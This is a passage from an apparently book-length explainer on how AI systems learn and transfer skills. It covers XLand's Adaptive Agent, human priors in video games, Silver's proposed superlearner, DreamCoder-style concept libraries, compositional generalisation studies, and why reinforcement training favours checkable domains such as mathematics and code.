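Another DeepMind project tried to make the trained system itself a learner. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained a single network, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), in a simulated 3D world called XLand. XLand can generate more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, each with its own rules for how objects interact. In one task, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. Some of a task's rules can be hidden, so the player has to discover them by experiment.

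Each attempt at a task lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but AdA keeps its memory of what happened. During training it had up to six attempts at each task, so it could do better by experimenting in the early attempts and using the results in later ones. An automatic curriculum chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the network at that point. The single-player version trained for 100 billion steps, which is over a century of play at normal speed.

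After training AdA, the team fixed its weights and gave it 1,000 generated tasks it had never seen. AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of them, entirely through in-context learning. The team also designed 30 tasks by hand and compared AdA with people who had practised in XLand. On most of these tasks, AdA's scores rose at least as steeply across attempts as people's did. The comparison is slightly unfair to the people, who complained that the game lagged.

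In one of the tasks, combining the wrong pair of objects leads to a dead end. AdA tried out different combinations in its first attempts, found one that worked, and then repeated it faster. This looks a lot like what a person would do, and AdA had learned to do it without any human examples. (A smaller agent coached it early in training, but that agent had also learned by trial and error from random weights.)

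AdA therefore started from scratch in both senses, but at different times. It was a blank slate when training began. By the time it was tested, only the particular tasks were new to it, and it had already had more than a hundred years' practice on tasks made from the same parts.

AdA's failures show most clearly how much it relied on that practice. It couldn't solve a hand-designed task that required using one object as a tool to move another, though people could. The team points out that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Human demonstrations sometimes helped AdA a great deal, but they couldn't make up for what its training tasks lacked. AdA also stopped improving after about 13 attempts. A version the team trained on up to 24 attempts, with a longer memory, kept adapting in sessions of more than half an hour.

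More varied practice made AdA a better learner. Bauer and colleagues trained networks of the same size on pools of 200 million and 25 billion tasks, and those trained on the larger pool scored higher on unseen tasks. The improvement was greatest on the tasks where AdA did worst. But all these tests took place inside XLand, so they don't show how AdA would do in an Atari game, let alone in contract law.

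### How much people bring to a new game

People can usually work out an unfamiliar video game in a couple of minutes, without training in a simulator first. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much of this speed comes from what people already know. They built a platform game, similar to *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player takes a key to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They also made versions that looked or behaved differently but had the same underlying layout and shortest solution. For each version, they recruited 120 people online and told them to finish quickly, but not what the goal was.

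| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Gravity pulls sideways | about 3 minutes |
| Arrow keys work in reverse | about 3 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Background patterns disguise platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Objects look like something else, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
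| Disguised platforms and ladders all look different | 7.6 minutes |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
| All the visual clues disappear at once | 20 minutes |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Players who could recognize the key and the door had a plan before they started, because they already knew that keys open doors.

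The most general assumptions mattered most. Knowing what a key or a ladder is for helped, but players lost more time when they could no longer tell where the objects were, or rely on things that look alike to behave alike. With all these clues gone, players took 20 minutes on average, eleven times as long as in the original game, and died about 40 times. Many said they could finish only by memorising the layout. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. If mostly struggling players quit, the average time understates the difficulty.

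Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement-learning program, to check that the altered games weren't simply more complicated to look at. They used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for such programs at the time. Removing the meaning of objects, disguising them among decoys or disguising platforms made no significant difference to the program, as expected, since it had no such knowledge to lose. But when similar things no longer looked similar, it needed nearly twice as many actions. The researchers attributed this to the design of its neural network, which processes similar patterns in the same way wherever they appear on the screen, so even this program started with a useful assumption built in.

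Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, a robot and a princess stood on the same platform, and rewards were hidden elsewhere. All 30 people assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that pressed keys at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

The experiment leaves open how much of the human advantage comes from priors. People finished a simple game in about a minute, using around 3,000 actions, while the reinforcement-learning program needed about 4 million. They spent 20 minutes on the hardest version of a larger game, which lacked their usual visual clues. At the same rate, that is about 60,000 actions, so they were still much more efficient than the program. They still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left and that games have goals. This knowledge may account for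 the rest of the gap, or people may have a better way of learning that gets more out of each attempt.

### What evolution can explain

Sutskever leans towards the second explanation. In his interview with Patel, he accepted that evolution may have helped people a great deal with seeing, hearing and moving, which their ancestors had to do well for millions of years. He thinks that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had seen very little of the world, and perhaps evolution explains that too. It is much less likely to explain people's ability in mathematics or programming, which are too recent. Since people learn those well, Sutskever suspects that they have a better general method of learning, and that complicated inherited knowledge is not the main reason for their success.

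This is a good argument against an inherited talent specifically for programming, but a weaker one against general priors that happen to be useful in programming. The assumption that similar things behave alike helps in a platform game and helps a student who has solved one equation and meets another of the same form. Such priors need not be inherited. Dubey and colleagues cite research showing that two-month-old babies already expect objects to hold together, while the ability to recognise particular objects quickly develops at around 18 to 24 months. People have years to acquire knowledge that algebra lessons don't teach before they start learning algebra.

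People don't learn mathematics without human data either. A 16-year-old starting calculus has had ten years of lessons, in a notation that other people took centuries to develop. But language models read far more mathematics than any student, so access to other people's knowledge can't explain why students learn from so few examples. Sutskever may well be right that people have a better learning method, but his examples don't support starting without human knowledge.

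### Silver's superlearner

David Silver, the lead author of the AlphaZero papers, wants to build a general learner without pretraining. He left DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. Huang and Lin of Sequoia, one of the company's main investors, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that Silver calls the planned system a "superlearner". It would discover everything through its own experience, from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs.

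The company has hired several people who worked on the systems described above. Wojciech Czarnecki, who devised an early version of XLand's rule system, will oversee its science team. Junhyuk Oh, who has used AI to discover new reinforcement-learning algorithms, will lead its work on reinforcement learning. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Google will supply the computing power, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Kahn's September article covers staff and funding but gives no experimental results.

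Silver explained much of the reasoning in April 2025, before the company existed, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). He wrote the essay with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who also works on continual learning. They argue that imitating people can make a machine competent at many things but probably not superhuman at the most important ones. They think developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model in mathematics, programming and science. New theorems and technologies are not in that data. An agent that learns from its own experience doesn't run out of data in the same way, because as it improves it can attempt harder tasks and learn from them.

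They want agents to live in a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, to act on the world as well as talk about it, and to reason in whatever way works best, even if it doesn't resemble human thought. Rewards should come from the measurable consequences of an agent's actions. If an expert grades an agent's proposals before they are tried, the agent can't discover a good idea that the expert fails to appreciate. A health assistant could instead learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. The user would still choose the goal and could say whether the results were satisfactory, so a small amount of human feedback would guide a large amount of independent learning.

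Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Because it began with human proofs, it supports learning mostly from experience, as Silver and Sutton advocate in the essay. The superlearner Huang and Lin describe goes further than that.

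### What a blank slate would give up

The obvious objection is that a learner that discards human knowledge also loses useful priors. It would have to discover for itself that objects persist, that keys open doors and, eventually, that diseases have causes. Players in the key-and-door game became eleven times slower without their visual clues, even though they kept the rest of their knowledge, which a learner starting from nothing would also lack.

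Silver and Sutton's essay offers a partial reply, which is that human data also contains human mistakes. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these views by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think a machine will have to do the same to get past ours. The princess game is a small example of the same problem, since a reasonable assumption made people miss most of the reward. AlphaZero, which never saw a human game, found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

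This is a strong case for letting an agent test and reject what people have taught it, but a much weaker case for teaching it nothing. A physics student can learn Newton's mechanics first and relativity later, and Newton's laws are a better place to begin than random guesses. A blank slate would be the better choice only if human ideas were so hard to unlearn that they outweighed the benefit of the head start. That could be true in some domains. AlphaZero shows that a machine can do without the head start in board games, where it can easily play huge numbers of practice games.

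AlphaZero could finish an 80-move practice game in about three seconds, at 40 milliseconds a move. A trial of a new drug takes years, so nobody can run 44 million of them. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement-learning agents never moved from simulations with clear rewards to open-ended real-world problems, and that human data gave later systems their breadth. They expect the next generation to combine that breadth with AlphaZero's ability to discover things, partly because agents can now use computers and other tools in the real world.

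They also suggest that an agent could build a model of the world and plan with it, which would reduce its need for real experience. MuZero already plans with a learned model, with mixed results. In Go, its play kept improving when it searched for a hundred times as long as it had in training. In Atari games, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulated futures per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because its model of those games was less accurate. A hospital or a company would be much harder to model than an Atari game.

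A superlearner would start from nothing only in its first domain. If it kept a single network, everything it learned about movement or physical objects would become a prior for the next domain. How quickly it learned later domains would depend on how much of that knowledge it could reuse. AlphaZero never had to reuse knowledge this way, because it used a new network for each game.

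## How do reusable concepts speed up learning in a new domain?

A reusable concept is knowledge, such as "key opens door", that a learner can apply unchanged to new tasks. In Dubey and colleagues' platform game, players who could recognise the key and the door finished much sooner than players who saw only plain blocks, probably because they had fewer things to try. Counting the possibilities makes this explanation more precise and also shows how knowledge can slow a learner down.

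### Learning as search

A game might have 10 basic operations, such as stepping left or picking something up, and a single six-step solution. With 10 choices at each step, there are 10⁶, or one million, possible sequences. A learner that knows nothing about the game may have to try most of them.

Suppose the learner already has a concept from an earlier game that can replace three of those steps, which shortens the solution to four. The learner now has 11 options at each step, the original 10 plus the concept, so there are 11⁴, or 14,641, candidates to search, about 68 times fewer than before. The reduction multiplies when a longer solution reuses the concept. If a 12-step solution uses it twice, the solution shrinks to eight steps and the number of candidates falls from a trillion to about 214 million.

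But the learner may also bring 99 concepts from other games that are useless in this one. The solution still shrinks from six steps to four, but each step now has 110 options. That makes about 146 million candidates, more than the learner would have with no concepts at all.

| What the learner has | Options per step | Steps | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic operations only | 10 | 6 | 1,000,000 |
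| One useful concept as well | 11 | 4 | 14,641 |
| The useful concept and 20 useless ones | 31 | 4 | 923,521 |
| The useful concept and 99 useless ones | 110 | 4 | 146,410,000 |
| The same library, with a good guide | 5 | 4 | 625 |

In this example, about 20 useless concepts cancel the benefit of the useful one. The last row adds a guide that estimates which options are worth trying. If the guide cuts the 110 options to five at each step, and the right one is always among the five, only 625 candidates remain. A large library is therefore a problem mainly for a learner that can't tell which concepts are relevant.

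Transfer is positive when old concepts shorten the solution enough to make up for the extra options they add, and negative when they don't. A bad guide can also cause negative transfer by leaving the right option off the shortlist, so the learner never finds the solution. Something like this happened to the players who assumed that the princess was the goal and missed most of the reward.

### How DreamCoder builds a library

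*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system that learns by this kind of search. The system solves a task by looking for a short program that does it. It starts with a few basic operations, then repeatedly solves tasks, compresses the solutions and trains a guide for the search.

In the solving stage, each task consists of a few examples. If one example turns "Alan Turing" into "A.T.", a program that solves the task should turn "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.". DreamCoder starts with the programs to which it assigns the highest probability and keeps up to five that work.

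In the compression stage, it looks for parts that its solutions share. Suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. Their code may look quite different, but both apply some operation to each item in turn. DreamCoder rewrites the programs in other forms that do the same thing until the common part is visible, then stores that part as a new concept. (There are about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite these two programs, so it uses a compact data structure that avoids listing them one by one.)

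DreamCoder adds a concept only if this reduces the combined length of the library and all the rewritten solutions. Roughly, a concept that stands for three steps adds three steps to the library and removes two from the solutions each time they use it, so the total length falls once the concept is used twice. This excludes concepts that only one solution would need.

The guide is a neural network that predicts from a task's examples which concepts the solution will use. Ellis and colleagues typically had only 100 to 200 tasks in a domain, too few to train it. DreamCoder therefore generates extra practice tasks, called dreams, by combining concepts from its library at random.

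Each cycle starts with a larger library and a better guide, so DreamCoder can solve harder tasks, and their solutions supply more advanced concepts. While learning to process lists of numbers, it invented a function that picks out the items meeting some condition. It used this function to build another that finds the largest number in a list, and then one that finds the second largest, third largest and so on. DreamCoder could then sort a list with a program of only five function calls, which it found in under 10 minutes. The same program written in the original operations has 32 calls, and a blind search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

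Ellis and colleagues also tested DreamCoder on 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition, with 10 minutes for each. It solved 3.7% of them before learning and 79.6% afterwards. Both the library and the guide contributed. In drawing and tower-building tasks, the full system learned to solve nearly all the test problems, while none of the alternatives, including versions without the library or without the guide, solved more than 60%.

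These results mostly show transfer between tasks in the same domain, because DreamCoder built a new library and guide for each domain. The physics experiment showed somewhat broader transfer. Starting with arithmetic and some general operations on lists, DreamCoder learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. It learned on its own the concept of a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and used it for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force.

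People probably don't choose concepts only by how much they compress. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a learner like DreamCoder partly accounted for the concepts people reused, but matched their behaviour only with added preferences, such as one for economical movements. The general approach is still used, even without neural networks. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that combines compression, search and hand-written pattern detectors. It solves 13.33% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to Chollet's original benchmark, using only about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

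### Libraries written by language models

A language model already has many concepts from pretraining and is good at guessing which ones a problem requires. Evidence is mixed on whether letting it save what it learns in a library improves it further.

LEGO-Prover, an early attempt in mathematics, uses a language model to write formal proofs, which a program can check, and stores lemmas (small theorems that help to prove larger ones) for later use. Its developers reported record results. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) then examined how the lemmas were used. In the paper's largest test, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, LEGO-Prover found 189 proofs. Thirteen contained a stored lemma word for word, but no lemma appeared word for word in more than one proof.

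LEGO-Prover also used about six times as much computing per attempt as a simpler method without a library. With the same computing budget, the simpler method proved 35.9% of the theorems and LEGO-Prover proved 17.5%. The gap was smaller with other language models, but LEGO-Prover never had a clear lead. Building a library takes extra computing, so a fair test has to give every method the same computing budget.

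Xujie Si, one of these critics, later worked on *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which does reuse its lemmas. *DreamProver* adapts DreamCoder's cycle to language models. It tries to prove about 100 training theorems with its current library and breaks the hard ones into smaller theorems. It then groups the results by similar meaning and prompts the language model for a more general lemma to cover each group. It keeps only the lemmas it can prove, and when the library is full, it discards the least used. After five cycles, the library has fewer than 100 lemmas.

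On average, 58% of those lemmas appeared in proofs of new theorems. Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system and counted how many of 154 inequality problems it could still solve with the language model GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Version of DreamProver | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 104 |
| Library built in a single pass | 76 |
| Single pass, without grouping similar theorems | 53 |
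| No library | 55 |

Without grouping, the library grew so large that the model had trouble finding the useful lemmas, and it did no better than with no library. The lemmas were also more specific, so size was probably not the only problem. Still, the result is close to what we would expect from the search example when a learner has too many concepts.

DreamProver builds a separate library for each branch of mathematics because Zhang and colleagues regard such libraries as "inherently domain-specific". They note that if the system didn't know which branch a problem belonged to, it might have to load several libraries at once. A general learner would face that difficulty all the time.

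In *ArcMemo*, Ho, Si and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini model a library of ideas written in words, taken from worked solutions to 160 of Chollet's grid puzzles. Early entries were occasionally too specific, combining counting, drawing columns and sorting, for example, so Ho and colleagues had the model save general operations with adjustable parts. On 100 new puzzles, the library raised the score from 55.17% to 59.33%. When the model got the whole library instead of a relevant selection, the score fell back to 55.17%.

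The gain is small, and the scores without a library varied by about three points between runs. Selection also made little difference once the model could retry failed puzzles, with scores of 70.83% against 70.00% after two retries. Ho and colleagues suggest that a model with more time can rediscover the ideas. A library should therefore help most when only a few attempts are practical.

### Components have to meet in training

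A program can copy a stored lemma into a new proof exactly, but a neural network stores its knowledge in weights, where a concept may not be separate enough from others to reuse. *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds* (Gangloff and Hůla, 2026) tests how well a small network can recombine rules it has learned.

Their worlds are variants of Sudoku on a 6×6 grid. In all of them, every row and column contains the digits 1 to 6 once each. Each world adds two to four rules from a pool of 49. Some rules forbid repeated digits in a box or along a diagonal, and others allow only odd or only even digits on a diagonal. Most link rows or columns. For example, one rule makes every digit in row 6 three more than the digit in the same column of row 1, wrapping from 6 back to 1.

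The network has about 1.1 million weights and works on a puzzle by running it through the same layers many times. Gangloff and Hůla trained it on 500 worlds, with 2,000 puzzles from each, and counted an answer as correct only if all 36 cells were right. They compared three versions. One got only the puzzle, one also got a symbolic description of the rules, and one got two solved puzzles from the same world. The description used up to four symbols per rule to give its type, whether it applied to rows or columns, its position and the size of any shift.

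The test puzzles came at four levels of novelty. The first and easiest level used new puzzles from worlds in the training set. The second used worlds with new combinations of familiar rules, and the third used worlds that paired rules from two groups that training had kept apart. The fourth used a new rule whose components had each appeared in training.

Gangloff and Hůla split this last level in two. They held back from training five rules that link columns. In one version, training included other rules that link columns, so each pair of components had occurred together in some rule. In the other, training included rules that link rows and rules that use columns in other ways, but none that link columns.

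| What was new in the test | No rule information | Description | Two solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 60.5% | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Combination of familiar rules | 65.4% | 98.5% | 95.4% |
| Pairing of rules kept apart in training | 63.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% |
| A rule whose components had met | 56.7% | 79.0% | 90.8% |
| A rule whose components had never met | 52.1% | 34.6% | 65.0% |

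The network recombined familiar rules almost perfectly when training had mixed them freely, but its accuracy fell sharply when the test required a new pairing. In the last row, the network did worse with an accurate description of the rules than with no information about them. A person who understood a link between rows would probably have no trouble with the same link between columns.

Solved examples worked better. Gangloff and Hůla suggest that the network relied too heavily on the description. It always had a correct description in training, so it never needed to work out the rules from the grid, and it had no other way to infer them when the description combined symbols in an unfamiliar way. The version without any rule information had to learn to use the clues in the puzzle.

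Gangloff and Hůla tested this explanation by blanking out the description for a random half of the training puzzles. Accuracy on the hardest new rules rose from 34.6% to 58.8%, which is above the 52.1% for no information but below the 65.0% for solved examples. Accuracy on new combinations of familiar rules fell only slightly, from 98.3% to 96.5%. These results support the crutch explanation, although the researchers did not look inside the network to confirm it.

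Adding the missing pairings to the training set helped more. When 100 of the 500 training worlds included other column links, the version with descriptions reached 79.0% on the same test puzzles. Training for twice as long did not help. In one test with no column links in training, accuracy was 36.4% after the normal schedule and 34.4% after the longer one.

The main result is fairly solid within this family of puzzles. In six further tests with other training sets and held-back rules, the version with descriptions scored 9 to 17 points lower than the version with no information, and the version with examples scored 8 to 15 points higher than the version with no information. But Gangloff and Hůla used only one small architecture and one way of writing the descriptions. They did not test any language models, which are pretrained on far more varied combinations and can reason in words before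 they answer.

### When a few combinations are enough

Reusable concepts can speed up learning because a learner can need to see far fewer than all of their combinations in advance. In *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) worked out how many combinations are enough in a simplified case. A "teacher" network makes each task by mixing a few modules, which are sets of weights. A "student" network has to discover the modules from examples of the tasks.

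Suppose there are six modules, and each task mixes two. The student trains on tasks that mix modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, or 5 and 6. These tasks cover every module, a condition that Schug and colleagues call compositional support. The student will still probably fail on a task that mixes modules 1 and 6. Its versions of modules 1 to 3 are compatible with each other, as are its versions of 4 to 6, but no training task mixed modules from both groups, so nothing made the two groups compatible.

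Adding one more kind of task, which mixes modules 3 and 4, solves the problem. The training set now has connected support because a chain of shared tasks links all six modules. The student can handle any mixture after training on only five of the 15 possible pairs. With 100 modules, a chain needs only 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so the training required grows in proportion to the number of modules, while the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

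The proof assumes that the student fits its training tasks perfectly, has unlimited examples of each, and is no larger than the teacher. The limit on size matters because a student with a spare module for every task could store each solution separately and never learn what the tasks have in common. In experiments with limited data, modular networks learned to recombine their modules when the conditions held, but ordinary networks did not.

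Gangloff and Hůla deliberately broke connected support by keeping two groups of rules apart. A single training world with a rule from each group would have restored it. Adding five such worlds to a training set of 500 raised accuracy with descriptions only from 67.6% to 70.0%. Accuracy reached 89.2% with 25 such worlds and 96.6% with 100. Their network needed many more links between the groups than Schug and colleagues' theorem requires, but far fewer than every possible pairing, since the 100 mixed worlds covered only 64% of the cross-group pairs in the test.

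### Do language models reuse concepts?

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar question in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Each task was a list of functions, such as "sort the letters, then keep only the vowels", to apply to a string of letters. After training on some sequences of functions, the models attempted others. "Direct" models gave only the final answer, while "step-by-step" models also wrote out the result of each function.

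In one set of tasks, every function replaced each letter with another according to a fixed random table. The direct models scored zero on new sequences, even those of just two functions, while the step-by-step models were nearly perfect. A new sequence of these functions combines into a letter table that a direct model wasn't trained on, whereas a step-by-step model only has to apply one familiar table at a time.

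Direct models seemed to do much better with functions such as sorting or finding the most common letter. Pruthi and colleagues found that this was largely because different sequences of these functions often have the same effect. For example, sorting a word and then finding its most common letter gives the same answer as doing these in the opposite order. When they removed such overlaps between training and test, accuracy fell from 70% to about 4%. A model can therefore appear to recombine concepts when it has learned the whole task in another form.

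They found the same dependence on overlaps in Google's Gemma 3-1B, a small pretrained language model. They also trained Meta's larger Llama 3-8B to predict the output of short computer programs. The training greatly improved its predictions for different programs that did the same jobs, but barely helped with programs that did other jobs. Here they couldn't control how the programs differed, so overlaps may not explain the whole gap.

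These results are encouraging for today's leading models, which usually write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. But step-by-step models also lost accuracy when functions appeared in positions that had been rare in training, and when sequences were much longer or shorter than those in training.

Some researchers have looked inside networks for reusable concepts. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested image-recognition networks on unfamiliar combinations of familiar features, and their accuracy dropped by 27% to 95%. Training on a greater variety of combinations solved the problem, while adding more images of the same combinations did not. The networks that handled unfamiliar combinations well tended to represent different features along perpendicular directions in their internal activity, so that one could change without affecting another.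 *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a similarly simple internal representation in a transformer trained only on Sudoku. The transformer solved 97.5% of new puzzles, but the study didn't test whether it could reuse what it had learned in a second domain.

Neither study examined a large language model, so neither can show whether such a model has one concept of a key opening a door or many separate versions for different kinds of story and game. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) describes the two possibilities for a model that learns from worked solutions. The model may recover the separate skills behind the solutions, which it can then use wherever their requirements are met, or it may learn a template in which the skills are entangled, which works only in contexts like those in training. Both kinds of model could do equally well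 in the domains they practised, and would differ only when a task required the same skills in an unfamiliar arrangement.

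## Why does training make agents strong in some domains and weak in others?

A model's skills may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks, so the domains its training covers matter a great deal. Pretraining covers some domains better than others, and the later stages of training make coverage more uneven.

### How practice piles up in a few domains

Pretraining uses whatever people happened to write down. They have published an enormous amount of computer code and worked mathematics, but much less about how an experienced nurse decides which patient to see first. A particular mistake is hard to trace to a gap like this. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever called pretraining very difficult to reason about, because any error might reflect a topic that the data supported less well.

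In reinforcement learning, rewards are much easier to compute in some domains than in others. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem when they assembled a public set of practice problems in six domains for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They collected about 685,000 problems and kept 92,000, including about a third of the mathematics problems but fewer than 2% of the 232,000 science questions. Science answers often come in free wording that a simple program can't check, so the team used another language model to judge them. They filtered the science questions more strictly, partly because that model's judgements were less reliable. Mathematics and code made up almost 80% of the final set.

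Developers then choose what to practise. Sutskever suspects that they often draw on public tests, without quite meaning to, because they want a new model to score well on release day. Patel joked that the human researchers are the real reward hackers. Many companies now sell practice environments, and Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, reports in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) that more of them than he expected have passed $100 million or even $1 billion in revenue. He considers their average product "remarkably low-quality", though the leading laboratories still find it worth buying.

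### One training update on a coding task

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, and ten tests decide whether the function works. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts the task several times and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, set out the calculation. If attempt *k* earns the reward *r*, its "advantage" is

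$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where r̄ is the average reward of the group and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards differ. Cheng and colleagues give code a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Say the model makes eight attempts and two of them pass. The average is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

| Attempt | Tests passed | Reward | Advantage |
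|---|---|---|---|
| A: clean solution | 10 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B: correct code after a long, mistaken detour | 10 | 1 | +1.73 |
| C: correct except when the largest number appears twice | 9 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D: code that doesn't run | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Four other failures | 0 to 9 | 0 | −0.58 |

The algorithm adjusts the weights to make every token (a word or part of a word) in A and B more likely in similar situations, and every token in the other six less likely. A cap discourages large changes in a single update.

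The update reinforces B's detour as much as A's clean reasoning, and it discourages C, which was nearly right, as strongly as D. These errors partly cancel out over many tasks, since detours usually lead to failure more often than good reasoning does. But training never corrects anything the tests leave out. Nobody checked whether a colleague could read the code or whether the user needed a different function, so the model improves in these respects only by accident.

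If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore works best where a model already succeeds some of the time, usually in domains that pretraining covered well. In a domain that pretraining barely covered, the model may have no successes to learn from, much as MuZero made no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

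The single grade is a bigger handicap in long tasks, because a pass or fail carries at most one bit of information whether the attempt took a minute or a month. Sutskever points out that a model trained this way learns nothing until it has proposed a solution. He expects developers to make more use of value functions, which estimate partway through an attempt whether it is going well. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, can tell that something went wrong before the game ends. But Sutskever thinks value functions would only save computing, since anything done with them could also be done without them, more slowly.

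### Mathematics, where answers can be checked

Mathematics has nearly everything this kind of training needs. There is a huge amount of written mathematics, with problems at every level of difficulty, and a program can quickly check an answer or a formal proof. Practice doesn't require a laboratory or patients, so a model can practise as fast as its computers allow.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the autumn of 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, offering a million dollars for each. OpenAI has also released hundreds of other results, many on questions that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had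 worked on for decades.

Patel grants that progress has been fastest in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify, such as finding counterexamples. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. They can both be right, because a program can check a proof but not whether a question was worth asking, so even within mathematics AI is strong in some areas and weak in others.

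### The two programming students

Sutskever explains the effect of all this practice by comparing two students. One wants to be the best competitive programmer, practises for 10,000 hours, solves every problem, memorises every technique and ends up among the best. The other finds it fun, practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel guesses that the second student will have the better career, and Sutskever agrees. He thinks today's models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate variations.

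The story is meant to explain why a model that excels in programming contests may introduce a new bug while fixing another, then bring back the old bug when the user points out the new one.

When Patel asked what the 100-hour student had been doing beforehand, Sutskever said only that such students have "it". In Chollet's terms, the student might have a better way of learning or better priors, such as those from a childhood full of puzzles, and the hours of practice don't show which.

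Doing well after 100 hours of practice is good evidence of a fast learner, but doing well after 10,000 hours is weak evidence either way, since a fast learner can also practise a lot. The story therefore suggests that a model's score in a heavily trained domain doesn't show how well it learns, not that the model learns badly. To find out how much practice carries over, researchers have to train a model in one domain and test it in others.

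### Learning by imitation and learning by trial and error

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 publicly available models that were good at mathematics. Most had not improved as much in other areas. The training method was the best predictor of whether gains carried over. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually improved in other areas too, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating worked solutions, often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

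These models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from Alibaba, on the same mathematics problems. One copy was trained to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, while the other attempted the problems itself and was rewarded for correct answers.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
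|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both copies improved greatly at mathematics and planning. The imitator got worse at programming and lost more than a third of its score for following instructions, while the other copy improved at programming and lost nothing.

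Huan and colleagues think imitation disturbs a model's existing knowledge more than reinforcement does, because it pulls the model towards someone else's way of writing. Their measurements only partly support this. On mathematics problems, imitation shifted the model's internal activity more than twice as far as reinforcement did. On tasks that need little reasoning, where the scores differed most, the two shifts were almost equal (38.2 and 36.9 on their scale).

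*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that a small model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 13% to 55% after imitation and to 65% after reinforcement, although neither stage used problems from that test. The second gain supports the advantage of reinforcement, but much of the first came from learning to present answers in the format the test required. Gains in other domains can therefore be partly due to better formatting rather than better reasoning.

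### Domains that need their own practice

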